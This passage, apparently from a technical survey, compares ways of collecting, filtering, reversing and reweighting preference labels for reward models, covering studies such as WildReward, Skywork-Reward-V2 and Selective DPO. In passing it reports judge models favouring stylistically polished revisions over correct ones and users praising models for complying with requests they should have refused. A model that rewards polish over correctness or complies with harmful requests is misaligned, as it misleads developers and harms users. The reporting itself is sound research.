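| Identifies the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Explains the fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The main text gives lower figures for Qwen3-8B, 42.7% without a complaint and 77.9% with the full one, but the gain is similar. Even the vaguest complaint improved Qwen3-8B's score by ten points, so a check that rejects "that's wrong" for vagueness discards useful feedback. Gemini gained about three points from "wrong" alone, which is small for a test on 400 answers. On answers where cause and effect were swapped, Gemini did five points worse with that complaint than without it.

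Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at cases where only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the fault. A judge model comparing the two revisions should always have preferred the fixed one, but it did so in only 54.6% of 205 cases for Gemini's revisions, and in 80.9% of 574 for Qwen's. Revisions written without feedback contained more stylistic changes, which the researchers think the judge favoured.

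The title overstates the result. Gemini repaired most of the faults without help, and when the judge compared each damaged answer with the original, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. Models can detect these faults when little else differs between two answers, but they are much less reliable when the wrong answer has also been polished.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 real complaints from public conversations. The share of answers that dealt with the complaint rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. When only the revision with feedback succeeded, the judge preferred it just 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. These figures are much weaker evidence than those for the artificial faults, because the automatic check for whether a revision had dealt with a complaint agreed poorly with people on real data, with a kappa of 0.24 compared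 with 0.81 on the artificial faults. Some of the judge's apparent errors may also have been correct choices, since satisfying a complaint doesn't make an answer better if the user was mistaken.

This bias could explain part of Liu and colleagues' disappointing WildBench scores, since a model produced those too, but it can't easily explain the gains that the same kind of judge measured on MT-Bench. The artificial faults show that an accurate complaint can contain information that an AI judge misses. That is a further problem for WildReward's fallback, because a judge that rates answers by its own assessment will tend to approve those whose faults it doesn't detect.

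### Complaints that apply to one person

A real complaint may be accurate but still teach a model something that doesn't apply to other users. In an example from Don-Yehiya and colleagues, someone asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The remark corrects the answer for that person, but a model trained on it in the ordinary way might start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

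They therefore had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether each complaint would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. It kept 47.9% of the complaints. An annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions and judged 86.1% correct and 7.3% incorrect. The annotator lacked the expertise to judge the rest.

The filter works well for the recipe, but its definition of personal feedback also covers remarks such as "Make it shorter." The frequent disputes over length in Zhang and colleagues' audit suggest that many people share that wish. If a filter deletes every complaint about length and tone, the developer won't learn if most users find the answers too long. The developer could separate common preferences from rare ones by counting how many different users make the same complaint about similar requests, and could keep the rare ones to personalize answers for the users who expressed them.

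Peng and colleagues applied a similar filter only to a test set. Two of them reviewed the complaints in it and removed those that reflected personal taste. They describe no such step for the training data, so a request for a vegan version could still count as a correction of a good recipe.

### Keeping the user's opinion separate from the judge's

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes a pipeline that records the two opinions separately. Its data came from senior software engineers at the company, who used a coding assistant in their daily work. A model read 125,528 of their conversations and recorded several things about each reply, including:

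- Polarity: whether the user expressed approval, disapproval or neither.
- Confidence: how certain the judge is of that reading.
- Fairness: whether the user's evaluation matches what the assistant did.

Under the instructions, the judge must record polarity without using its own view of the answer, and must reconsider if its reasoning contains a word like "objectively". If the assistant writes a function that never stops running and the engineer replies "Looks fine," the judge records polarity as positive and fairness as "unreasonable". The developer can then leave that approval out of the good examples without labelling it a complaint. The fallback in WildReward's rules combines the user's opinion and the judge's in one label, so they can't be separated afterwards.

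Context also matters for replies that look neutral. When an engineer runs the assistant's code and pastes the resulting error message, the reply is negative because the engineer is reporting a failure. The same reply would be neutral if the assistant had asked to see the error message.

After the first message of each conversation, 76.6% of replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The judge's confidence was high for 81.8% of the negative replies but only 18.7% of the neutral ones. It rated 98.9% of all evaluations as reasonable and classed only about 0.8% of negative replies as blaming the assistant unfairly. Specialists checking code in their own field are probably more accurate than the general public. The fairness judge is also a model, so on harder problems it might dismiss a correct complaint about a fault it can't detect.

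The researchers then tested how to handle the parts of a conversation that users disliked. The table shows average scores on three sets of programming tasks after ordinary training to imitate the assistant, with different weights on the disliked parts.

| Weight on disliked parts | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1 (same as the rest) | 41.8% |

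Discarding the disliked parts gave worse results than training the model to imitate them like everything else. The researchers conclude that failed attempts still contain useful material, which makes sense for code, where a mostly sound attempt may have one bug. But giving the disliked parts half weight was worse than giving them none, and this uneven pattern suggests that small differences here may be due to chance.

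A method that makes disliked parts less likely and approved parts more likely worked better, raising the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software repairs, from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on an internal test from 14.8% to 28.1%. The model still learned to imitate the neutral parts as ordinary text, so an answer stayed in training even when the user's reply to it gave no clear opinion. *The Verification Horizon* reports no run that tests the fairness field or drops the neutral parts.

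### Who and what drops out

A user's reply can only label the answer before it, so the last answer in every conversation has no label. Half the coding conversations ended within three rounds. Some of those engineers presumably left because they had what they needed and others because they had given up, and both look the same in the data.

People also differ in how readily they comment. Sharma and colleagues found in interviews that some users don't know they can comment, and others start a new conversation instead, so there is no complaint to collect. Suppose novices and experts each receive 1,000 bad answers, and novices complain about 5% of them and experts about 30%. The training data then contains 50 complaints from novices and 300 from experts, although both groups received the same number of bad answers. The experts' complaints are probably also more specific, so a later check for vagueness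 would widen the gap.

Users can complain more easily about faults they can see. They can tell when code doesn't run, and errors in carrying out the task made up 56.6% of the complaints in the coding data. When users can't easily check an answer, their explicit approval measures how convincing it was. Someone who gets wrong advice about a tenancy agreement, for example, may thank the chatbot and discover the mistake months later.

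Praise is also more common after creative requests. Liu and colleagues scored WildChat requests on several qualities, and those followed by praise averaged 0.55 for creativity, compared with 0.24 for random requests and 0.25 for those followed by complaints. They scored lower than both other groups on technical accuracy. A reward model trained on single answers could therefore learn to score stories high and technical answers low, whatever their quality. Peng and colleagues found that WildReward was much better than conventional reward models at separating liked from disliked answers across different requests, but recognizing the kind of request would also help on that test. Comparing answers only within the same kind of request would remove this advantage.

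Some of the praise is also harmful to learn from. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that users tended to praise a model for complying when it should have refused. Peng and colleagues checked for unfair complaints about refusals, but not for thanks for harmful answers.

WildReward also filters out other material before any reply reaches the judge: conversations in languages other than English and Chinese, requests that need images, web searches or an attached document, requests of fewer than five words, and conversations with more than 20 turns of history. Many of these exclusions are practical, but people who use a chatbot to work through long documents, or who write in Spanish, have no influence on the resulting scores.

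A developer can measure part of this loss by paying people who know the subject to rate a random sample of answers whose replies were neutral or missing. If the reward model agrees with those ratings as often as it does on answers with clear replies, excluding these answers has probably done little damage. If it agrees less often for some languages or kinds of request, the developer knows where to collect more feedback.

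## Skywork-Reward-V2: checking 40 million preference pairs

A developer can also check feedback that others have published. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public datasets, kept 26 million and trained eight reward models on those. They tested several parts of their filter separately, so their work gives the most direct evidence of how checking affects a reward model. ICLR lists the paper as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

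At least 39 million of the original labels came from language models or automatic rules, because the researchers put every pair with an original human label into the first stage of their filter, which handled fewer than a million pairs. People checked a small part of the pool in that stage, and reward models trained on the resulting labels checked the rest in the second.

### A guideline for each pair

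Before anyone judged a pair in the first stage, language models wrote five notes about it:

- Task category, such as coding or advice.
- Objectivity, meaning whether the choice depends on facts or on taste.
- Controversiality, from low to high.
- Desired qualities, meaning what the user would want from a good answer.
- An annotation guideline, which explains how to decide between these two answers.

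A guideline can settle a dispute like the one over the radiator, just as the written criteria in Jin and colleagues' test can, but here a model decides whether the tenant's safety matters more than brevity.

Annotators could correct the notes, which were mostly sound. In a check of 500 items, people accepted the controversiality level 91% of the time and the objectivity label 87% of the time, and rated the guidelines 4.0 out of 5 on average. The resulting labels record which answer fits the guideline, but users may have other priorities. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss minority preferences.

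Annotators also followed a written protocol with rules for each kind of task. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They could consult chatbots but had to make the final judgment themselves. A model often marked answers to objective questions as correct or incorrect in advance to save time. Annotators who see these marks may accept them too readily, so some of the human labels may largely reflect the model's judgment.

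Many public pairs contained little for annotators to judge. In some, the user had asked something vague, and both answers asked for clarification in slightly different words. If an annotator couldn't tell which answer was better, the researchers discarded the pair. Unlike the 2017 robot experiments, this rule doesn't distinguish a tie from a "can't tell". The researchers also prioritized objective pairs with low controversiality. According to the models' notes, about three quarters of pairs were objective and about three quarters had low controversiality.

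Fewer than 20 trained annotators, including some of the paper's authors, did this work. They judged 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week for about nine months, which implies a total of roughly 80,000 to 120,000 pairs, at most 0.3% of the pool.

### Finding pairs that the reward model gets wrong

The researchers call the labels that people verified "gold" and those that language models produced "silver". The first stage had eight rounds, each with three steps:

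1. Train a reward model on the silver pairs and test it on the gold ones.
2. For each gold pair, find similar pairs in the unchecked pool, and take more of them where the reward model did badly.
3. Have several language models label the new pairs, with up to eight similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples.

In the second step, similarity depends on the prompt and the notes. Let p be the probability that the reward model gives to the verified choice. If p is 0.5 or less, the model does not favor the verified choice, and the method takes eight similar pairs. Otherwise it takes 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is four when p = 0.6 and one when p = 0.9.

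CLARIFY, the robot-control method, looks for pairs that are easy for people, while the Skywork method looks for pairs that are hard for the reward model. A developer can want pairs that meet both criteria, because a false date that someone with a search engine would easily spot may still mislead a reward model.

In the third step, each language model judged a pair several times. The researchers took each model's most common verdict and combined these across models, so that no single model's bias would determine the label.

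### Automatic checks on the rest

The second stage was fully automated. The researchers used the best reward model from the first stage and a second one, the gold model, trained only on gold pairs. They kept a pair's original label if the gold model agreed with it and either the other reward model or the language-model judges agreed too. About 14 million pairs, or 35%, failed this test.

This is an agreement filter in which the votes come from models. A pair can fail because either its label or the gold model is wrong, and the filter doesn't show which.

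The 26 million pairs that pass and are used for training are mostly ones that a reward model already ranks correctly. This stage still produced the largest gains in an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs. The new pairs covered many more prompts and answers, which probably helped even where the labels were predictable. Returns also diminished quickly. About 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early version, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

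### What the ablations isolate

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to see what that part contributes. The full process took too long to repeat, so Liu and colleagues ran their ablations of the annotation method on only the first round of the first stage. They started with a seed model trained on an existing set of filtered pairs, then varied what the annotators were given to work with. Scores are averages over reward-model benchmarks.

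| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over seed model |
|---|---|---|
| No new annotation (seed model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, plus the five notes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| The same, plus the full protocol with search and other tools | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Ordinary human judgments raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. The notes, including the guideline, added another 0.7 points, and the protocol and its tools added 2.1. The search engine, the chatbots and the written rules were all introduced in that last step, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 2.1 points came from people checking facts and how much from better models doing it for them.

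The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs in each condition. Before the experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on each set and found that the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from plain human judgment is smaller than that difference, and the 0.7-point gain from the notes is barely larger. Only the gain from the protocol is clearly larger, though it comes from a single round.

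A second ablation varied who did the checking. When language models relabelled the pairs without human guidance, the score rose by 0.1 points. With human curation as well, it rose by 2.3. Adding similar gold pairs to the language models' prompts raised it by another 0.9, for a total gain of 3.2, the same as the full protocol's gain in the table.

Liu and colleagues conclude that human curation is crucial, but the table suggests more narrowly that careful human work helps when people have the means to check answers. People who saw only the conversation and the answers added almost as little as models working alone. Another test supports this. People who judged gold pairs without language-model tools matched the verified labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. Models alone matched 75% and 63%, and models guided by human labels and similar gold pairs matched 93% and 84%.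 The last method had an advantage, because its examples came from the same gold set that supplied the correct labels.

Adding more data helped little unless the data was checked. In the early version, training on 12 million additional unchecked pairs in the second stage did not improve on the seed model. Training on almost all the popular public datasets together gave an average score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset.

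The filtered sets produced better reward models than the unfiltered ones despite being smaller, so the amount of data can't explain the gain. This makes the results easier to interpret than Ali and colleagues' test of full consensus, in which the filtered set did worse but was also much smaller.

### Reversing rejected labels

The researchers also tried reusing the 14 million filtered-out pairs by swapping "chosen" and "rejected" in each one. They added these pairs to the other 26 million and trained another reward model from the same starting point. It averaged 88.6 over seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 without the reversed pairs, and scored higher on every one.

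People judged random samples of kept and reversed pairs to check whether the new labels were right. The researchers repeated the test using other reward models to filter the pairs.

| Reward models used as the filter | People agree with kept labels | People agree with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older Skywork models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
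| Best model and gold model together | 86% | 92% |

A binary label that is nearly always wrong is as informative as one that is nearly always right, provided someone knows that it is usually wrong. If people agree with 92% of the reversed labels, the originals were right only 8% of the time, and each label carries about 0.60 bits whether or not it is reversed. The kept labels, with 86% agreement, carry about 0.42 bits each. If the two older models had chosen which labels to reverse, four in ten reversals would have been mistakes, and each reversed label would have carried about 0.03 bits.

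The rejected data was therefore useful once the filter had identified the error, but most of the useful information was in the prompts and answers rather than the original labels. When both reward models prefer answer A, the filter keeps the label if it was already A and reverses it if it was B, so the pair ends up labelled A either way. This largely amounts to relabelling the whole pool with the reward models' verdicts. If the original labels had added much, people should have agreed with the verdicts more often on the kept pairs than on the reversed ones. They agreed less often, though the kept pairs may have been harder to judge.

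If the agreement rates held across the pool, about 59% of the original labels matched people's judgments, and reversal raised this to 88%. The first figure looks too low, since models working alone matched 63% to 75% of the gold labels. The researchers don't give their sample sizes, and the sampled pairs may have been unusually doubtful. Even so, a high error rate would help explain why 12 million unchecked pairs were of so little use.

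Reversal also depends on good human guidance. Liu and colleagues tracked the scores from the seed model through the eight rounds, with and without it.

| Training data | Seed | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus reversed pairs | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 | 74.5 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
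| The same, plus reversed pairs | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Reversed pairs raised the score at all nine measurements with human guidance, by 2 to 5 points each time, but lowered it at seven of the nine without guidance. The table also shows that filtering without human guidance was two points ahead of no filtering by the eighth round. That is more than the 0.1 points that models alone added in the earlier result, but far less than the gain from filtering with guidance.

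Reversing labels is riskier than deleting them when the labels record real differences of opinion. Suppose ten people judge the radiator pair, six choose B and four choose A, and both reward models score B higher. Ordinary training on all ten votes gives B only a modest lead. Deleting the four votes for A leaves only the six for B. Reversing them produces ten votes for B, including four from people who chose A.

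That rarely happened here, because nearly all the original labels came from models. A developer who reversed human votes would need to confirm that they were errors, for example by checking the disputed fact. Correcting for noisy labels statistically, by adjusting the loss for an estimated error rate, at least doesn't assign anyone a choice they didn't make.

Liu and colleagues call the benefit of reversal "purely empirical" and say they lacked the budget to examine the reversed pairs closely. Some may contain judgments that few people share or that current benchmarks don't test.

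### What the benchmarks leave out

A filter that keeps clear-cut pairs will look good on a test made of clear-cut pairs, so the seven benchmarks need the same scrutiny as the training data. They include RMB, which covers 49 kinds of everyday task, and RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench.

| Benchmark | Where its correct answers come from | 26 million pairs | With reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
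| RewardBench | Pairs built to differ in quality, with manual checks | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | Programs, models and manual checks | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| PPE, human preference | Users' votes between two chatbots | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| PPE, correctness | Questions with known answers | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| RMB | GPT-4's ratings, with human checks | 86.4 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | Small errors added on purpose | 92.8 | 96.0 |
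| JudgeBench | Difficult questions with known answers | 80.0 | 83.4 |

Some pairs in *RewardBench* (2024) contain answers from models of very different strength. In one easy subset, the better answers come from a version of GPT-4 that beat a common reference model 98% of the time, and the worse ones come from a small model that beat it 26% of the time. Even in a subset labelled "hard", the win rates are 95% and 50%.

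In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) filtered more carefully, but they also favored clear cases. They started with about 3,000 prompts and kept 1,865. For questions of fact, they used an answer only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate. For safety, they were deliberately conservative where users might disagree about what a model should do. They chose to test accuracy because people's preferences are subjective. That is reasonable for a test with one correct answer per question, but it leaves out most of the pairs that an agreement filter would remove.

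Liu and colleagues also found a strong preference signal when they read through several of the test sets. They suggest that this may be why training on clear preferences improved their scores so much, but they didn't measure it.

Skywork-Reward-V2's tests of public datasets offer some indirect evidence. A reward model trained on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' answers, scored 69.4 on PPE's human-preference part, the highest of any single dataset. That part of PPE also comes from Chatbot Arena. The model scored only 52.2 on RewardBench 2 and 58.4 on RM-Bench. The model trained on the dataset with the best overall average scored 63.1, 66.7 and 71.4 on the same three tests. Raw votes may contain more mistakes, or they may record tastes that the other benchmarks count as mistakes. In either case, a developer who chose training data by average score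 would pass over the dataset whose reward model best predicted users' votes.

This bias can't explain the whole success of Skywork-Reward-V2. Its lowest score of the seven was 77.3, on the human-preference part of PPE, but that was still 13 points ahead of the best earlier open reward model. Llama-3.1-8B also averaged 40.9 on four tests after reinforcement learning with one of the new reward models, compared with 34.4 with an older Skywork reward model. Language models judge the answers on tests of this kind, so these results have their own weaknesses, but they don't depend on clear-cut preference pairs.

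A high benchmark score does not guarantee that kind of benefit. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the paper that introduced PPE, reports that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after training. Liu and colleagues also found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on other benchmarks did not consistently improve.

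### Reading the "Ties" score

The "Ties" subset of RewardBench 2 contains 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." Malik and colleagues wrote the questions themselves with help from AI models. The subset records no disagreement between people, so it does not test how reward models handle disputes.

The score has two parts. Every correct answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose the correct answers "red" and "green" score 5.0 and 2.8, and the wrong answer "brown" scores 2.5. The order is right, but red is 2.2 points above green, while green is only 0.3 above brown. A language model trained on those scores would learn to answer "red" nearly every time.

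The Skywork method did not do badly on Ties, even though it discards undecidable pairs and Chen and colleagues found a similar lack of constraint in models trained only on clear preferences. The new reward model scored 81.2, compared with 74.1 for an older Skywork model also based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. With the reversed pairs, the new model scored 83.9, but that further difference is only about three questions, too few to mean much.

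Comparisons between reward models of different sizes are less useful. With the same 26 million training pairs, a Qwen3 version with 0.6 billion parameters scored 34.0 on Ties and one with 8 billion scored 72.9. Two much larger models that judge answers against written criteria scored highest, at around 90.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama version still led the RewardBench 2 ranking in 2026, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026). Some researchers leave out the Ties subset, so averages from different papers may not be comparable. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, excludes it because it doesn't fit the paper's evaluation method. With or without Ties, a high average doesn't show that a reward model can recognise a dispute like the one over the radiator.

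## Close and doubtful labels: remove, seek out or give less weight

A developer without Skywork's nine months of annotation often has only a model's scores to identify doubtful labels. When a pair keeps a high loss in every training run, the label may be wrong, the answers may be nearly equal, or the difference may be too subtle for the model. Some researchers have recommended deleting such pairs, while others have recommended training almost entirely on them.

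### Removing the hardest pairs

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some pairs are too hard for a given model and that training on them does harm. To measure difficulty, they split the data in half at random, train a model by DPO on each half and calculate its loss on the other half, which it hasn't seen. They do this for three random splits and take each pair's average loss as its difficulty.

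This ranking is fairly stable. The researchers trained four models ten times each and recorded when each run learned to separate the answers in 300 unseen pairs. The runs learned the pairs in much the same order, and the average loss had a correlation of about 0.93 with that order.

Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose labels come from a model. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to answers from versions of GPT-4.

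| Model and training data | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, all pairs | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B, easiest half | 27.1% | 28.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, all pairs | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, easiest half | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

The size of these gains is uncertain because the figures for training on all pairs come from another team's paper, and Gao and colleagues chose the cut-off of one half from earlier runs on the same AlpacaEval prompts, though with a different judge. Those earlier runs are better evidence for the main claim. They covered four models and two datasets, with one training recipe for each combination, and leaving out the hard pairs helped every time. Presenting the easy pairs in order of difficulty made little further difference.

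Removing hard pairs also removed mathematics examples, and scores fell on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Mistral scored 30.4% after training on all pairs and 14.5% after training on the easiest half. The researchers attribute the drop to both the missing examples and the answer format, since the model often gave the right number in a conversational reply that the scoring program rejected. Training on the easiest 60% instead raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models also scored 1 to 6 points lower on GSM8K than with ordinary DPO.

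### Training on only the hardest pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend keeping only the hard pairs. They calculate each answer's DPO score using two versions of a public model, one from before preference training and one from after it. They then keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

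The researchers rank gaps by signed value, so the smallest gaps are the most negative, not the closest to zero. A pair with a gap of −3, where the model gives the recorded choice a probability of only 5%, ranks ahead of a pair with a gap of 0. If the model contradicts the label in at least 10% of pairs, it would have labelled every selected pair the other way.

This doesn't fit Qi and colleagues' argument for their method, which is that the training signal is strongest when the gap is zero. But the gradient on the gap is only half its maximum there, and it keeps growing as the gap becomes more negative. Their argument excludes negative gaps by assuming that well-labelled data has none, but their method selects pairs with negative gaps first.

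They tested the method on SHP, a dataset of human preferences, and on three datasets whose labels they class as synthetic. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model and, separately, an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and length-corrected AlpacaEval scores for the DPO model.

| Dataset | Reward model: hardest 10% | Random 10% | All | DPO: hardest 10% | Random 10% | All |
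|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork (older set) | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The hardest tenth beat a random tenth in all eight comparisons. The case against using all the data is weaker, because the full set gave a better reward model than the hardest tenth on three of the four datasets. With DPO on the Skywork data, even a random tenth beat the full set, so part of the hardest tenth's gain there came simply from training on less data.

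The Skywork average also obscures a large drop in reasoning. The reward model that Qi and colleagues trained on only the hardest tenth scored 77.9% on Chat-Hard, nine points above the one trained on everything, but its Reasoning score was 61.4%, compared with 83.5% for the model trained on everything. Gao and colleagues removed the hard examples instead, and their performance in mathematics fell.

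The claim that 10% to 15% is the best share of the data comes from reward models trained on SHP alone. Their accuracy was 70.6% with 10% of the data, 71.1% with 15% and 70.1% with all of it. These differences are too small to justify treating the exact share as a rule for other data.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

Gao and colleagues delete examples from the same end of the difficulty ranking that Qi and colleagues keep, and their different definitions of difficulty don't explain the conflict. The DPO loss rises as the signed gap falls, so if the same model did the scoring, ranking by high loss and ranking by small signed gap would give the same order.

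The choice of scoring model probably isn't the main reason. Gao and colleagues use models trained on the rest of the same dataset, while Qi and colleagues use an outside model. But Qi and colleagues got similar results with three different outside models, and Gao and colleagues still saw some benefit when a smaller model did the ranking.

The two studies made different comparisons. Gao and colleagues show that training on the easiest half of the data can beat training on all of it, while Qi and colleagues show that the hardest tenth can beat a random tenth. These findings could both be true if models learn little from a very small set of easy pairs, and Gao and colleagues did find that keeping too few of the easiest pairs hurts performance. Qi and colleagues also compare their method with Gao and colleagues' Selective DPO, but they give it only 10% of the data and describe it as using reward-model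 uncertainty, which isn't how Gao and colleagues define it.

Wrong labels could explain why hard pairs do harm. To test this, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of one dataset. Performance still fell, and they concluded that label noise wasn't the main cause. But this test can miss a lot of noise, because reversing a group of labels helps only if more than half are wrong. If 30% of the hardest labels were wrong, reversing them all would make 70% wrong. A more selective test on UltraFeedback used the reward model ArmoRM to choose which labels to reverse, and the raw AlpacaEval score rose by about half a point on each of two models. This small gain supports their conclusion better, although the test catches only the errors that ArmoRM can detect.

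Their own examples suggest that wrong labels are common at the very hardest end of the list. One of the three hardest prompts is a request to punctuate a phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected answer does so, while the chosen one adds a long, unrequested description of the route. In another, the chosen answer gushes ("Oh my gosh!") and never picks one of the options offered. Similar gushing answers are rejected in all three of the easiest pairs. A model that learns from most of the data that gushing answers are rejected will have high loss on the exceptions, so high loss may mark labels that go against the general pattern, whether they are mistakes or one annotator's taste.

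Not all hard labels can be wrong, though. Qi and colleagues' reward models scored 71% to 76% on RewardBench after training on only the hardest tenth. If most of those labels had been reversed, the models should have learned to prefer worse answers and scored below 50%.

Gao and colleagues favour model capacity as the explanation. They trained Qwen models of three sizes on progressively harder pairs, and performance peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one. Larger models may be able to learn subtler distinctions, but they may also be better at sorting the pairs, which would move the peak later by collecting wrong labels at the end of the list instead of scattering them through the middle. Qi and colleagues' reward model was smaller than any of these and still gained from hard pairs, which also fits poorly with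 the capacity explanation, although Gao and colleagues claim their principle only for DPO.

The most likely explanation is that the hard end mixes wrong labels with correct ones that are very useful for training, in proportions that vary by dataset. To test this, a developer could rank one dataset with one model, divide it into ten equal bands, and train separately on each band and on a random tenth. People would then recheck a sample of labels from every band. The Skywork team avoided the problem in its first stage by using human-verified labels. Neither Gao's nor Qi's method can identify a disputed comparison, because a pair with one label doesn't show whether a second annotator would have agreed.

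### Llama 3's rule for similar answers

Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models describes an industrial precedent for discarding close pairs, which used people's ratings instead of a model's loss. Annotators rated the preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better than the other. Meta trained both its reward model and its language model on pairs in the top two levels, and discarded pairs with similar answers.

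Llama 3's rule and Selective DPO remove different pairs. If an annotator catches an error that a model misses, the pair gets both a high loss and a strong rating, so Llama 3's rule keeps it and Selective DPO may delete it. Dropping slight preferences from HelpSteer2-Preference would remove about 43% of the pairs that had passed the agreement filter. Like deleting ties, it would also leave few labels to limit the score gaps between good answers.

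### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

A developer can also keep a doubtful label and change how training uses it. Suppose each recorded label has a known chance e, below one half, of being the reverse of the true one. The corrected loss is

corrected loss = [(1 − e) L(label) − e L(reversed label)] / (1 − 2e),

where L is the ordinary loss. On average, this equals the loss that the true label would have given. To see why, let a be the loss for the true label and b the loss for its opposite:

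- With probability 1 − e the recorded label is true, and the corrected loss is [(1 − e)a − eb] / (1 − 2e).
- With probability e it is reversed, and the corrected loss is [(1 − e)b − ea] / (1 − 2e).

In the average, the b terms cancel. The a terms add up to [(1 − e)² − e²]a / (1 − 2e), which equals a.

For the radiator pair, the ordinary loss was 0.37 for a label of B and 1.17 for a label of A. With e at 20%, the corrected losses are 0.10 and 1.44. If B is the true choice, four labels in five are B, and the average corrected loss is 0.37, the same as the ordinary loss for a label of B.

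The average is right, but single labels now swing further from it. The two possible values differ by |a − b| / (1 − 2e). Under the Bradley-Terry model, a and b differ by exactly the score gap g, so the variance is

e(1 − e)g² / (1 − 2e)².

| Error rate e | Weight on recorded label | Weight on reversed label | Variance at a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | −0.13 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 1.33 | −0.33 | 0.44 |
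| 30% | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.31 |
| 40% | 3.00 | −2.00 | 6.00 |
| 45% | 5.50 | −4.50 | 24.75 |

When an item's error rate e is one half, its label is a coin flip, and no correction is possible because the denominator, 1 − 2e, is zero. Just below one half, the correction magnifies labels that carry almost no information, so the least reliable labels affect the reward model most. A developer who knows each item's error rate can prevent this by multiplying the item's corrected loss by 1 − 2e, which cancels the denominator. The item's influence then falls to zero as e approaches one half.

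A single error rate for the whole dataset gives the wrong correction when errors depend on the item. Suppose half the pairs are clear, with 5% of labels reversed, and half are close, with 35% reversed. If the developer corrects every label using the average rate of 20%, the average loss is 1.25a − 0.25b for clear pairs and 0.75a + 0.25b for close ones, where a is the loss for the correct label and b is the loss for the reversed one. Training then pushes the two responses in clear pairs too far apart and still gives the reversed label a quarter of the weight in close pairs. These errors don't cancel out because they affect different pairs.

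The formula also assumes that every pair has one true label. If seven of ten annotators choose B and the developer sets e to 30%, the average corrected loss is the same as if all ten had chosen B, so the loss no longer limits how far B's score can rise above A's. This is right if the other three annotators clicked the wrong button, but if they preferred a guide without a preamble, the correction discards their opinion just as a majority vote would.

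### Estimating a separate error rate for each answer

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate error rates for each answer separately. It covers single answers labelled good or bad, and gives each answer two rates, where μ is the chance that a good answer is labelled bad and ν is the chance that a bad answer is labelled good. When both rates equal e, the loss becomes the formula above.

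A small network guesses μ and ν for every answer. The method uses the guesses to convert each recorded label r, which is 1 or 0, into an estimate of the true one:

estimated label = (r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

It then compares the answers and their estimated labels with the trusted set by optimal transport, which matches one collection of points to another so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. Here the distance between two answers is small if they have similar meanings and similar labels. Training adjusts the guessed rates to reduce the total distance, and the corrected loss then uses the final rates.

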